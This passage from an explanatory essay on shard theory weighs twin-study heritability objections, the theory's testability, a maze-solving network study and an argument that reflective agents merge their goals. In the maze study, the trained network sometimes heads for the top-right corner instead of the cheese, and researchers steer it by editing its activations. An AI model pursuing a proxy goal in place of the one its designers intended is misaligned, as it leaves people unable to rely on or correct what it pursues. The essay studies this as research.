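The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected in *The heritability of human values* (2022) that shard theory attributes too much to learning. He cited a 2015 analysis of twin studies that covered 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins. The average heritability was 0.49, and growing up in the same family typically had a negligible effect. He also reported that political values are about 40% heritable.

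Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that goes with differences in their genes. It doesn't measure how much of any one person's values her genes determined. Twin studies often estimate it as

2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If a trait's correlation is 0.5 between identical twins and 0.25 between fraternal twins, its heritability is 0.5, and a shared home accounts for none of the variation.

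A commenter on *The heritability of human values* replied that learning from scratch doesn't rule out inborn structure. Designers of an image-recognition network decide in advance which layers connect and how the network treats neighbouring pixels, but it still learns what to recognise. The commenter also thought inborn rewards change during life, as when sex drive rises at puberty. This could explain why genetic influences on some values appear only later in life, which Miller had considered a problem for shard theory.

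People might also inherit slightly different reward systems and then learn different values through them. Supporters compare this to skill at mathematics, which seems to be heritable although evolution is unlikely to have wired any mathematics into the brain. Genes could instead affect how well a person learns mathematics.

Twin studies may also count some effects of upbringing as genetic. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability*, Sasha Gusev, a leading critic of these studies, points out that their heritability estimates include interactions between genes and the shared family environment. Suppose certain genes make children love reading, but only in homes full of books. Identical twins in such a home share their genes and books, so they turn out more alike than fraternal twins. Twin studies attribute this extra similarity to genes, though the books were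 just as necessary.

High heritability is therefore compatible with learned values. The small effect of a shared home is harder to explain, since parents often praise and punish their children for the same things. Supporters can reply that each child has her own history of rewards, inside and outside the home. But with that reply, the theory would fit almost any degree of similarity between siblings.

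### What would count against the theory

Shard theory has no precise definition of a shard, no agreed way to find one in a person, and no way to predict how strong a particular shard should be. When someone asked for predictions that could prove it wrong, a supporter suggested testing its assumptions, because the theory would fail if the brain didn't learn from reward. That test could disprove the theory, but many other theories make the same assumption, so confirming it wouldn't favour shard theory over them. The supporter acknowledged that the theory rules out few values in advance, because a person's shards depend on what has rewarded her in the past.

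The theory does imply that people should pursue a goal more strongly in situations like those in which it was rewarding. The cinema-goers who ate stale popcorn fit this prediction, but they could simply have had a habit of moving their hands from bucket to mouth. In a better test, people would have to get the popcorn in a way they had never used before, such as by solving a puzzle, so that the habitual hand movement would not help. If regular popcorn eaters worked harder at the puzzle in a cinema than in a meeting room, the surroundings would seem to have triggered a goal rather than just a movement.

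### Two goals in a maze

Researchers can look for separate goals more directly inside an artificial neural network. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that another team had trained to find cheese in a maze. Turner supervised the work and later cited it as evidence that trained systems develop several shards for different situations.

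At every step, the network receives a picture of the whole maze and chooses to move up, down, left or right, or to stay put. It was trained on 100,000 mazes for 200 million steps. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 by 5 squares at the top right, and reaching it earned a reward of 10. The way to the cheese was therefore usually also the way to the top right.

Mini and colleagues then tested the network with cheese anywhere in the maze. Sometimes it went to the cheese, and sometimes it headed for the top-right corner instead. Each maze had only one path between any two squares, so the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a single "decision square". Across 5,239 mazes with a decision square, the network reached the cheese about 71% of the time.

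The researchers tried to predict its choice from three distances: the straight line from the cheese to the corner, the straight line from the decision square to the cheese, and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. These predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would reach the cheese. Using the distances removed more than a third of the errors, but they didn't fully explain the choices.

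The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps. This is odd for a planner that minimizes steps, since cheese just behind a wall may be many steps away. It makes more sense if the sight of nearby cheese triggers a response. Pope and Turner's baby similarly grabbed juice at first only when it was in front of her.

About halfway through the network are 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations that roughly matched the layout of the maze. In 11 of them, high values marked the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced the values in these 11 channels with values from another maze. This changed the network's most likely move at the decision square in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. These 11 channels therefore seem to affect the network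 mainly through the information they carry about where the cheese is.

The researchers could also redirect the network by changing one of the 32,768 activations in that layer. When they set a single value in one cheese-tracking channel to +5.5, the network often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Similarly, activating FC2 cells in a different place gave the fruit flies a different heading.

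This method couldn't steer the network everywhere, and it worked less well for targets far from the path to the top-right corner. To compare methods, the researchers calculated the network's average chance (a geometric mean) of making the right move at each step towards the target. In mazes 13 squares wide, this average was 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all 11. Moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network probably had other ways of tracking the cheese.

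In another experiment, the researchers recorded how the network's activations differed with and without cheese. Subtracting this difference made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. They made a similar adjustment for the corner, and adding it made the network more likely to go to the corner, while subtracting it had no effect. When they subtracted the cheese adjustment and added the corner adjustment at the same time, they got both effects.

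The two pulls thus seem at least partly separate, as shard theory would predict. But if the network simply added them together, the researchers should have been able to turn each one up or down. They could not do so in every case, possibly because some of the pulls were already near their limits.

Mini and colleagues found evidence that the network pursued several goals, but not evidence against planning. The network sees the whole maze, so it could work out a route before its first move. It could also have learned to recognise promising turns without comparing routes. The experiments didn't test whether it considered routes that it then rejected.

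The foraging agents in Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2025) also had several needs, but the team examined their networks mainly for memory and signs of planning. The results therefore don't show whether each need had a separate circuit.

### Would the shards merge?

A commenter on *Shard Theory: is it true for humans?* accepted shard theory for very basic systems that learn from reward but asked whether larger ones might develop higher-level goals. The forum post *Value Formation* argues that they would, because an agent that can reflect on its heuristics has good reasons to combine them.

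The argument starts with an agent whose heuristics earn perhaps half of the possible reward. The world is too complex for heuristics alone to do much better, so training adds a general ability to search for actions that would bring about a given result. Aiming this search directly at the reward would waste what the heuristics have learned, because that knowledge is built into responses that the search can't access. The heuristics therefore direct the search at first. For example, pain can trigger a search for ways to end it, and fear can keep certain plans from coming to mind.

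The agent then begins to use its search to study its heuristics. It observes when each heuristic becomes active, imagines how that heuristic would respond in other situations, and works out what the response tends to achieve. The agent can then pursue those results directly, often by better means than the original response.

At this point, the agent has reasons to merge its many goals into fewer. Conflicting goals can waste money, as when someone pays for a gym membership every morning and pays to cancel it every evening. Checking a long list of goals before every decision is also slow, and goals tied to familiar situations may not help in new ones.

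One of the post's examples is a vain man who grew up with expensive cars and silk pillows. On reflection, he concludes that he liked them because they showed high status. He is then happy to trade them for yachts and champagne, a trade that would have made no sense to him as a child.

When two goals conflict, such as smoking and staying healthy, the stronger one may suppress the weaker, or the person may find another way to meet the needs behind the weaker one. A smoker who realises that he smokes to relax and to feel cool might carry a stylish fidget toy instead.

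The result can depend on the order in which the agent combines its goals. Suppose someone enjoys reading about spiders and looking at pictures of them, but panics when one is near. If she lives where spiders are rare, she may decide that she likes spiders, and later add "from a distance" when she moves somewhere with more of them. If she had met real spiders from the start, she might instead have decided that they were interesting but too frightening.

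Even this argument doesn't guarantee a single final goal. There may never be a reason to merge a taste for certain fruit with an opinion about commas, and *Value Formation* allows for an agent that ends up with a shorter list of more general goals. Some heuristics may also interfere with this merging. A person may reject any reasoning that implies she should hate her friends, or decide to keep a moral rule even though she could replace it with a broader aim.

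A person's shards may be harder to unify than those of an AI system that has stopped learning. In a person, a merged goal can become a new shard, and rewards that would have strengthened the old shards strengthen it instead, so a mistaken merger may last. The AI system could undo a bad merger and try again, because its original heuristics no longer change.

All of this comes from a simplified model rather than an experiment. How strongly an agent needs to merge its goals should depend on how much their conflicts harm it. Having two goals did the maze network almost no harm during training, because the cheese was always near the corner. Likewise, a person who likes quiet at home and noise at a football match may lose nothing by having both preferences. In this model, the search also works out what the heuristics are for and combines their goals. An animal with no such search would have to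 leave its conflicts to arbitration, however harmful they became.
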